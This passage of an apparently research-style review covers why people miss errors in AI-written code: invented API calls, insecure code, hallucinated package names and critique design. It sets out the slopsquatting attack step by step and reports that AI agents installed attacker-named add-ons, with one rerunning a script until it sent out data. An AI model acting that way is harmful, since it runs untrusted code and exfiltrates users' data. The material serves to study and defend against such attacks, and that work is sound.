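`np.abs` takes the absolute value of each component, so for the vector (3, −4) it returns (3, 4) rather than the length, 5. The program may or may not fail afterwards, depending on how it uses the result. A call to an invented function can also go unnoticed through many test runs if it's in a rarely used error handler, because Python doesn't check that a function exists until it reaches the call.

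Code often runs but gives the wrong result. On one set of data science tasks used by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, 76.8% of GPT-4's programs ran but only 47.7% were correct, so about 29% ran and gave a wrong result, compared with 23% that failed to run. Many of the wrong results probably came from faulty logic rather than an API, but they show that a successful run is weak evidence that code is correct.

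Software can catch some invented calls before anyone runs the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested tools that compare code with descriptions of the libraries it uses. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the non-existent features, depending on the model and tasks, though sometimes for the wrong reason. The researchers estimate, based on a manual check, that such tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77%.

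Asking another model is less dependable. In *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a model acting as judge missed eight invented calls in each of two sets of code. In one set, half of the calls it flagged were valid. A rule-based checker raised no false alarms, but it missed some invented calls that happened to match real API elements.

None of these studies measures how often human reviewers catch API mistakes in AI-written code. The puzzle experiments come closest, but people wrote those programs, and some of the questions pointed directly at the dangerous input. Reviewers at work get no such hint, so they could do worse.

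*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. They said that most kinds of bug in AI-written code were easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type, but that misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases were harder to diagnose. However, respondents could only describe the bugs they had noticed.

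If a developer or coding agent runs the code and its tests before review, many invented API calls will fail before the reviewer sees them. The remaining API mistakes will more often be ones that cause no error or test failure, and a reviewer may be unable to recognise these without knowing how the function behaves.

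## Why do developers accept security flaws and non-existent packages in AI-written code?

A developer who accepts insecure AI-written code may have failed to recognise the flaw, not looked for it, or trusted the tool. Trust can lead to an inspection miss, if the developer sees no need to check, or to a reporting miss, if the developer notices something odd but assumes the tool is right. Because it can lead to either, trust is not a separate kind of miss.

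### The 2022 experiment

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 47 people, mostly university students, solve short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web, and the instructions described the problems as security-related.

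| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is inside "/safedir" (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Participants with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the group without it had only 14 people, so each of them counts for seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The paper's figures for SQL injection are inconsistent. In the text, 36% of participants with the assistant and 7% of those without it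 wrote vulnerable database code, but the table gives 21% for those without it, and a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

On every task, participants with the assistant were more confident, on average, that their code was secure. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Participants who gave insecure answers also tended to trust the assistant more. On the file task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. But only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely, and they may have trusted it less because they knew enough to see its mistakes.

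Several cases that Perry and colleagues describe look like knowledge misses. One participant received encryption code that did not return the authentication tag, and assumed from this that the tag wasn't needed. CriticGPT flagged the same flaw in its sample critique. Another participant was thinking about the right kind of problem, since they asked the assistant to refuse files outside "/safedir", but they accepted code that only checked whether the path started with "/safedir". That check is weaker than the one discussed earlier, which at least converted the path to its full form first.

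Participants who solved the file task securely either knew about that conversion already or found it by searching the web. The researchers suspect that people with the assistant searched less. If so, the assistant kept those who didn't already know about the conversion from finding out about it.

A third participant wrote tests for the signing function and submitted the code after they passed. The tests checked whether the function worked, not whether it was secure. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, so reading it could have exposed the problem. This could be an inspection miss, or the participant may not have known that a signing library can work correctly and still be insecure.

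Security experience made people less willing to copy the assistant's code on some tasks. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while those with it copied 7%. The two groups copied at almost the same rate on the signing and file tasks.

### Experiments that found little or no harm

Other experiments did not find the same harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced at most 10% more security bugs than those without one. Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C. Participants with access to GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task, but there was no difference on the easier one.

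Jost and colleagues' own experiment was much larger. They recruited freelance developers through Upwork and analysed 159 of them, 53 in each of three groups. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Everyone built the same small web application in Python, in which users register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers asked the developers to pay attention to security, then checked each working application for five common flaws and gave it a point for each flaw it did not have.

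| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The average score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Gemini and 2.26 with the paid one. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Programming experience did have a significant effect, and Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience.

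That contrast is less sharp when the two effects are compared by size. After adjusting for experience and other factors, the researchers estimate that developers avoided 36% of the flaws without AI and 46% with paid Gemini. The paper's results table gives an odds ratio of 1.23 for each additional five years or so of experience, although the text also gives 1.43. At 1.23, five more years would raise the 36% to about 41%. The estimated benefit of the paid tool was therefore about twice that of five more years' experience, but less certain.

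Developers who reported some security experience scored slightly lower than those who didn't (1.95 against 2.20), a difference that could be due to chance. Jost and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have made them careless. Their data offer little support for this, because developers' confidence in their security skills, measured by questionnaire, did not predict their scores.

#### What the freelancers overlooked

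The most common flaw was vulnerability to cross-site request forgery, in which another website causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended, such as one to delete a link. Almost every application was open to this attack, including those by developers who used no AI, so trust in Gemini can't explain the flaw. Only four participants said they had taken measures against request forgery, while 19 mentioned measures against SQL injection, and nobody described request forgery as a difficulty. Jost and colleagues infer that few developers were aware of the attack, but they didn't ask participants about this, so some may have known of it and not thought of it.

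For password storage, by contrast, Gemini seems to have supplied knowledge that many developers lacked. Some participants said it had helped them choose a method of hashing (scrambling) passwords, and one said it had suggested approaches they would not have thought of. But it did not always suggest secure storage unprompted. Another participant said its first answers stored passwords as plain text, which they noticed because they already knew how to store passwords.

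A lack of knowledge can also lead a developer to reject good code. One participant replaced Gemini's syntax for a safe database query with their own, then learned that Gemini's was correct.

One participant trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure, so they could not have judged it by reading it. Another gave the paid version as a reason for not checking, saying "it must generate good code, right?"

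Overconfidence was common in this study, but it had little to do with AI. Participants rated the security of their own solutions at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini, although the average application avoided only about two of the five flaws. Perry and colleagues had found that people with an assistant were more confident than those without one, but that difference almost disappears here. The participants in this later study were mostly working developers, and they had a better tool.

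These results have two limits. The researchers had to trust participants to use only their assigned tool, after excluding 30 who admitted to doing otherwise. They also saw only the finished code, so they can't tell whether a flaw came from Gemini or from the developer. Both seem to be common sources of flaws. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) examined code from developers' real chats with ChatGPT and confirmed 56 security flaws, 31 in code the model wrote and 25 in code the users supplied.

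### Fourteen coding sessions

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched developers accept AI-written code. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, and 14 then agreed to complete a programming task with Gemini 2.5 Pro while thinking aloud. The engineers could add a feature to a web application, set up a new project or fix a bug. The task descriptions did not mention security.

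None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first prompt, even though they had just been talking about security. Two later caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or said they were happy with code that contained flaws.

The two successes came about in different ways. One engineer was building a feature that lets users update their profiles. She saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change anyone else's profile by sending a different ID. The other engineer finished his task and then asked the model whether any security concerns remained. The answer included attacks that overload a server with requests, which he admitted he had not thought of.

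Bappy and colleagues call the missing security requirements a "prompting gap" and write that it "was not a knowledge failure". They point out that participants who had named common types of vulnerability in the interview still left security out of their prompts. This is good evidence that lack of knowledge doesn't explain the prompts, since anyone who can describe a type of attack can ask a model to prevent it.

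It is weaker evidence about why 12 engineers accepted the code. Someone can know that access control matters without recognising that a user ID in a request breaks it. The researchers say the two successful engineers differed from the others in their specific security knowledge and their habit of checking. To separate these two causes, the researchers could have told the other 12 that a flaw remained and let them look again, as the warning experiment did.

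Some of the engineers' comments do suggest that they missed flaws because they did not look. One said that AI tools made him lazy and that he would "overlook things, not read line by line". Another was satisfied with his result but said he would not have been at work, so the low stakes of a research session may have caused some of the misses. Most participants rated their trust at only 4 to 7 out of 10, and many said they did not rely on AI for security-sensitive code. Developers' stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check. The study had no sessions without AI for comparison.

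Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and co-authors gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers containing insecure suggestions, such as protecting passwords with MD5. Developers often accepted these suggestions, but security prompts and guidelines made them less likely to do so. A security instruction similarly helped code reviewers.

Developers can also put the reminder in the prompt. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build 100 web applications with and without an added paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems, but the applications declared roughly twice as many outside packages, which gives reviewers more to check.

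### Packages that do not exist

A package is a bundle of code that developers install from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can exploit this. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, breaks the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the package names it invents.
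2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model's code refers to the invented name.
5. The developer runs the install command, which downloads the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's computer.

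This is known as slopsquatting, a name that came from an April 2025 conversation about registries' error logs, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Those logs record requests for packages that don't exist, so they could show which invented names developers are trying to install.

#### How often models invent packages

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, and *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) found that they often do. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

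To measure repetition, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can find the persistent names by repeating prompts.

The 19.7% is the share of package names that were invented, not the share of programs containing one. Only 7% of the models' outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task would need. A developer who never asked this would have seen fewer invented names.

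Churilov put the same prompts to five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one such name. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer far behind the commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took names directly from the code and did not ask the models follow-up questions. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

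All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. An earlier version of the paper listed 127, but 26 of those came from correct code. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. A reviewer who searches PyPI for the import name can make the same mistake and report an error that isn't there.

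Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Letting the models retrieve relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave five newer models prompts from real users and found that 47 of the 403 different Python module names they used, about 12%, were invented. A much smaller share of the code would contain an invented name, because popular real modules appear repeatedly.

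#### Do attackers use the names?

The best-known test began when Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models repeatedly told users to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist under that name. He uploaded a harmless package with the name, and according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people followed a model's advice.

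Attackers have registered few of the invented names that researchers have tracked. Churilov followed 2,282 names for about six months in 2026, and people registered 25 of them (1.1%). One contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

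Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives a second-hand account of a near miss at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package whose name it had invented, and an attacker had already registered that name with malicious code. The company requires staff to check any package an AI recommends. An engineer looked at the package's source page, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

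*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) shows that the attack also works on AI agents that install software themselves. The researchers registered add-ons for AI personal assistants under names that the assistants tend to invent, and got their code to run through three assistants already on the market. In one case, an agent fixed an error in the researchers' script and reran it until it had sent out the data they wanted. No person checked the names before the agents installed the add-ons, so these are not cases of a human evaluator missing an error.

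Wrong package names can also come from a company's own documentation. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found instructions for AI agents on some websites that pointed to packages nobody had registered. They registered one of the names, and a large company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour. An agent or a person who checked the documentation would have found the name there.

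### When the lookup passes

Developers can't spot an invented package by reading the code more closely. They have to look the name up, because it looks like any other and PyPI alone lists about 857,000 packages, far too many to remember. A tracing miss is hardly possible, since there is no chain of logic to follow.

By the definitions above, a developer who accepts an invented package name without knowing that it doesn't exist has made a knowledge miss, even though looking it up takes seconds. Failure to look can be a second cause, as when an engineer at a company with a rule like Softjourn's knows what to check but skips the check. None of the package studies recorded whether developers looked names up before installing them, so they can't show how common either cause is.

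The fact that the developer needs also depends on who has registered the name:

| State of the name | What a lookup shows | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered it | No package | That the package does not exist |
| An attacker has registered it | A package | Who published it, and when |
| An unrelated project uses it | A package | What the package does |
| The registry has removed malware under it | No package, or an empty placeholder | That the original was malicious |

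If an AI invents a package name that nobody has registered, the install command fails and the developer can see the mistake. Once an attacker registers the name, the command succeeds and running it does the damage. Trying the code catches many invented API calls, but it is therefore the wrong way to check an unfamiliar package.

Spracklen and colleagues warn that finding a package in a registry does not show that it is safe. Its age and download count are better evidence, and they were enough at Softjourn. But Lanyado's test package would have looked popular after three months, so a developer may need to check the real project's website for the name of the package to install.

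A developer who looks up a wrong package name may find a real package even if no attacker has registered the name. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

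A reviewer may therefore need different knowledge to judge the same line of code in April than in November. Explaining a miss later requires knowing what the registry contained on the day of the review. Churilov handled this by comparing each package's creation date with when the model produced the name, and counted the name as invented only if the package was created later or never.

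## When is the logic too long or too scattered to trace?

A reviewer can look up an unfamiliar package name, but can't look up an error that comes from how several lines of a program fit together. To find one, the reviewer has to remember what one part of the code does while reading another. Even reviewers who know every relevant fact can lose track of a value or fail to connect the two parts.

### A five-line program

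Working memory holds about three to five chunks, which are groups of items remembered as single units. People lose these chunks as time passes and other information interferes. An experienced developer may read a five-line loop as "add up the prices" and remember only that, while a beginner has to keep track of the counter, the running total and the current price. Because knowledge affects how much people can trace, the boundary between knowledge misses and tracing misses isn't always sharp.

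Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, use a five-line Python program to show how quickly the load builds up. Here it is with different variable names:

```
def f(a, b, n):
    return b - n + a
n = 1 + 4
m = 8 - n
print(f(n, m, f(3, 5, m)))
```

The function `f` takes three inputs, subtracts the third from the second and adds the first. A reader can work out what the program prints in six steps:

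| Step | What the reader works out | What the reader has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculate `n` | 1 + 4 = 5 | `n` is 5 |
| 2. Calculate `m` | 8 − 5 = 3 | `n` is 5 and `m` is 3 |
| 3. Start the outer call to `f` | The first two inputs are 5 and 3, and the third needs another call | Both inputs, their order, the unfinished call, and that `m` is 3 |
| 4. Start the inner call | Inside it, `a` is 3, `b` is 5 and `n` is 3 | These three values, the two waiting inputs and the place to return to |
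| 5. Finish the inner call | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | The result, 5, and the two waiting inputs |
| 6. Finish the outer call | `a` is 5, `b` is 3 and `n` is 5, so 3 − 5 + 5 = 3 | The program prints 3 |

At step 4 the reader is keeping track of about six items, although some are still visible on the page. The name `n` makes this harder because it stands for 5 outside the function and 3 inside the inner call. A reader who uses 5 by mistake gets 5 − 5 + 3 = 3 for the inner call, and then concludes that the program prints 3 − 3 + 5 = 5. Someone could also make this mistake because they don't know that a Python function has its own `n`.

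### How people lose track

Crichton and colleagues ran four online experiments with people who had passed a short Python test. Each experiment began with 15 participants, who agreed not to use pen and paper.

The first experiment measured memory alone. Participants saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then gave the value of every variable. They remembered about seven on average. That is more than four, perhaps because nothing interrupted them and they could group the pairs. Scores varied widely, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or more.

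In the second experiment, participants worked through a program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. On average, participants made their first mistake around line 8. Crichton and colleagues counted 101 mistakes and classed 53 as substitutions, in which the participant seemed to have used another variable's value. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t instead of b. The other 48 were calculation errors, which typically came around line 3 or 4, while substitutions typically came around line 7.

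The count of substitutions may be too high. Any wrong answer that matched a possible mix-up of variables counted as a substitution, and by line 7 there are so many variables that some arithmetic errors would match by chance.

Reviewers can normally look back at the code, and the last two experiments allowed this. In the third, the whole program was on the screen, but each expression stayed blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it. In about half of the trials, participants started at the top and worked down. In the rest, they started from the last line and looked up values as they needed them. With this second strategy, they went back more often to lines they had already seen, which the researchers took as a sign of forgetting. In the fourth experiment, which showed one function at a time, the two strategies led to similar numbers of return visits.

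Going back to a line takes time, but it recovers the forgotten value. A substitution is more dangerous in a review, because someone who confidently remembers the wrong value has no reason to go back. However, the experiments used random arithmetic. Real code has meaningful names and familiar patterns that help people form chunks, but it also has complications that these programs left out, such as variables that change.

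### Logic in several places

Logic is also harder to trace when the relevant lines are far apart, even if there is little to calculate. In the 1980s, Letovsky and Soloway used the term "delocalized plan" for a piece of program logic spread across separate parts of the code. Dunsmore and colleagues later argued that object-oriented programming had made such plans more common. In this style, programmers divide a program into classes, each with its own data and functions, and a single operation may pass through several of them.

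A delocalized defect is one that a reviewer can find only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code, or can find much more easily that way. The discount bug is an example, because one function returns 15 and another expects 0.15.

Dunsmore and colleagues developed a way of reading code to help reviewers find defects in scattered logic, but it did not significantly increase the number they found. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) summarises this work and reports that in a later experiment, the method helped reviewers find more defects per hour.

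### Fifty reviewers and 22 defects

Baum and colleagues tested whether people with more working memory are better at finding delocalized defects. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, each reviewed one small change and two larger ones. The reviews took a median of 84 minutes in total. The changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor written in Java that none of the participants had worked on. The changes already contained three defects, and the researchers added 19 more.

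| Change | Files | Lines shown | Defects | Delocalized defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 2 |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 3 |

The small change let users rearrange the columns in a file browser. Its delocalized defect involved a function and a call to it in another file, simplified here:

```
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
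```

The function expects the old position first, but the call gives the new position first. If a user drags column 2 to position 4, the program moves the data for column 4 to position 2. Each line looks reasonable alone, so to catch the error a reviewer has to remember the argument order in one line while reading the other. The other two defects in this small change were mistakes in boundary checks, which a reviewer could spot within a single function.

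After the reviews, 45 participants took a working memory test that had them remember letters while doing arithmetic. The median score was 45 out of 50. So many people scored near the top that the test could not distinguish among the best of them, which makes any relationship between working memory and review performance harder to detect.

Baum and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

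| Defects found | Correlation with working memory score |
|---|---|
| Delocalized | 0.24 |
| Other | −0.01 |
| All | 0.05 |

Kendall's correlation compares every pair of reviewers. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that the reviewer with the higher memory score found more delocalized defects in about 62% of pairs. This correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the one for all defects was not. The paper calls the association moderate in its abstract but "rather small" in its results section.

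Time spent reviewing correlated with finding delocalized defects (0.44) more strongly than it had with success in the security and file-order experiments, where the link was weak. How often participants reviewed code in their normal work also correlated with finding these defects (0.31). Spending longer on a review may help more with delocalized defects than with other kinds, although participants chose their own review times here too.

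### What the correlation says about one miss

A correlation across people can't explain why one reviewer missed one bug. Suppose two reviewers miss the reversed column positions. The first scored 50 on the memory test but scrolled past the call, which is an inspection miss. The second scored 30, read both lines and forgot the order, which is a tracing miss. We couldn't identify either cause from the test scores alone.

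The correlation might also have a different cause. Researchers can't give people more working memory to test its effect, and people with high scores may differ in other ways. In this experiment, they tended to feel fitter and have more Java experience.

Some of these explanations are less likely because the other defects showed no correlation. Reviewers who were just more alert or motivated should have found more defects of every kind. This is the study's best evidence that holding and combining information matters in its own right. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had tested whether the two correlations differed by more than chance, since they had only 45 scores.

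Tracing misses can be common even if the correlation is small. If a defect is too demanding for everyone, reviewers will miss it whatever their memory score, and no correlation will appear. Reviewers can also make up for a poor memory by scrolling back or searching, as some participants did. Working memory made no detectable difference in the API puzzles, but those puzzles fitted on a single screen.

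### Smaller changes

Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. Some defects were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared one type that appeared in both sizes of change, a function call with its inputs in the wrong order. Participants found this defect 76% of the time in the small change. Large change A had two such calls, and participants who reviewed it before the other large change found one 36% of the time and the other 32%.

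Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain this drop. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A first, 19 had already found the reversed call in the small change. Ten of those 19 then missed the first reversed call in change A, although they had just recognised the same problem and the code in front of them was all they needed to find it.

It is harder to say whether reviewers lost track of the logic or didn't look. A large change gives them more to remember and more to skim. If memory were the main reason, people with low memory scores should have done especially badly on the larger change, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They could not rule out lower motivation. Tiredness was also possible because the small review always came first, but it probably played little part, since participants did about equally well on the reversed calls whether change A was their second review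 or their third.

Teams can split a large change into smaller ones for review. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple Java game, spread over seven files. The changes improved one enemy's behaviour and reorganised code shared by all the enemies. Half of the participants received the changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. Those with two pull requests reported fewer problems that weren't real, but splitting the changes did not affect how many defects participants found or how well they understood the reasons for the changes.

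Splitting could make a delocalized defect harder to find. If a team puts `columnMoved` in one pull request and the call to it in another, a reviewer of either sees only half of the defect. Splitting pull requests by purpose, as in this experiment, is safer than splitting them just to make each one shorter.

### Putting related files together

An alphabetical list of files can put a function far from the code that calls it. Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), and only about 10% considered this order optimal. Of the 2,093 answers about what makes changes to several files hard to review, 836 concerned understanding the effects of a change across files, and another 439 concerned keeping track of how files depend on one another. One developer described the problem as "Getting the whole changeset into my head at once." About 41% said they rearranged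 the files mentally or with other tools, and one usually kept the next three to six items of their own order in mind. Reviewers who keep an order in mind have less working memory left to follow the code.

These are opinions, and experiments have not yet shown that a better order prevents misses. Baum and colleagues showed each participant the two large changes, one in an order that kept related parts closer together and the other in a worse order. Participants found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The badly ordered change was rated as more complicated by 26 people, and the well-ordered one by 13. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it may have missed a real benefit.

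*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test by other researchers in which 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when a tool reordered the files, though they may not have found more bugs. They also got somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

Project records show at most a small effect of file order. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked whether each changed file was later part of a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference may reflect reviewers' attention fading in later files, as *First Come First Served* found, or the alphabetical order, which puts different kinds of file at the top and bottom. The measure is also crude, since a later bug fix may be unrelated to the change under review.

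The same records don't fully support the advice to keep changes small. Bug fixes were least common after pull requests of around ten files and more common after smaller or larger ones. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not show reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that developers make many small changes to files that are already troublesome.

Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60% (1 − 0.913¹⁰). But files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later than files without comments. Rahman and colleagues point out that reviewers may comment on a file because it is complex or controversial, and that a reviewer may have read a file without comments carefully and found nothing wrong.

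### When an AI agent writes the change

AI tools have made large changes more common, according to developers at one large software company. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 of them and surveyed 2,590, though not everyone answered every question. In the survey, 47% said that changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Of those who could compare, 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Developers also reported changes in how often they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, with 47% saying it now happened more often and 19% less often.

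One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way people nearly always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. To catch the error before the merge, a reviewer would have had to connect the change with its effects elsewhere in the product. That could be a tracing miss, but a reviewer who didn't know about the other code, or never opened it, would have missed the error for a different reason.

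Related logic can also be spread over several pull requests. On another interviewee's team, some open pull requests depended on one another, so nobody could know what merging one would do. Even reviewers with good memories can't trace logic through code that their colleagues are still changing.

Many developers now use AI to help them trace logic. In the survey's section on using AI for review, 79% said they used it to understand a pull request, and some interviewees had it show how the changed parts fit together. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether this helped anyone catch more errors.

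AI reviewers have trouble with scattered logic too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. AI reviewers did worse on larger changes and on bugs that required reasoning about code in more than one place. Limits on human working memory can't explain those failures, so part of the difficulty must come from the bugs themselves. A reviewer has to work out which distant pieces of code matter before combining them.

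Often no person comments on an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents were the only reviewers of 58% of the agent-written GitHub pull requests that had received a review. People may have read some of these without commenting. About a quarter of the comments people did leave on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

Controlled experiments on how people review agents' changes to several files are hard to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a close alternative, though each of its tasks involved a single function. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could reread the requirements, run the code and edit it, and they knew the checks covered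 only basic behaviour. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases.

When participants left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They also spent about half as long on the task as those who fixed the defect, 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8.

Some of these misses probably involved reasoning. Dissanayake and colleagues report that some participants misinterpreted evidence of the defect, while others ran only general checks that could not have revealed it. After the first round of tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Participants were more familiar with the setup by then, but the feedback did not teach them more Python, so many of the first-round misses probably came from not checking closely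 enough. Reviewers miss errors for reasons other than limited working memory even when all the code is in one function, and a miss in a ten-file change may have the same causes.

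## Which misses does a critique repair, and which does it leave or add?

A critique can repair every kind of miss. It can point a reviewer to a line they skimmed, supply a fact they lacked, spell out steps they failed to follow, or persuade them that a problem they dismissed is serious. Most critiques do several of these things at once. The gains from CriticGPT's critiques and from those in the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues therefore show that some misses were repairable, but not what caused them.

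A narrower critique would repair fewer misses and reveal more about their causes. Suppose three reviewers have missed the flaw in the path check, which uses `startswith` to decide whether a file is inside "/safedir". Here is what three wordings would probably do for each of them:

| Critique | Reviewer who skimmed the line | Reviewer who misunderstands `startswith` | Reviewer who understands it but didn't think it through |
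|---|---|---|---|
| "Look again at the line that checks the path." | Finds the flaw | Still misses it | May find it on a second try |
| "`startswith` compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends." | Finds it, because the comment names the function | Can find it by working out an example | May find it |
| "`/safedir_other/notes.txt` passes the check, so the function opens a file outside `/safedir`." | Finds it | Finds it, and can run the code to confirm | Finds it |

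Wording a comment to give only one kind of help is hard. A comment that states only a fact about `startswith` also reveals which line to read. When an error involves two places, a comment on location can do part of the reviewer's tracing. "Look at `final_price`" leaves the reviewer of the discount code to discover that `discount_for` also matters, but "compare `discount_for` with `final_price`" tells them which two functions to consider together.

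Few experiments have varied the wording of critiques. The closest test of a comment that gives only a location is the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, in which an "AI-generated" label made people look at code for longer without reading it more closely. But the label didn't indicate that anything was wrong, and it also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

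Jain and colleagues tested something close to a fact-only critique by showing crowd workers search results and quotations without the AI's verdict. On sentences where the AI had low confidence, this evidence raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. No other form of help in the study achieved both. The forms that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. The researchers note that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

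Showing people answers is riskier. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly, and they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

### A comment on one bug

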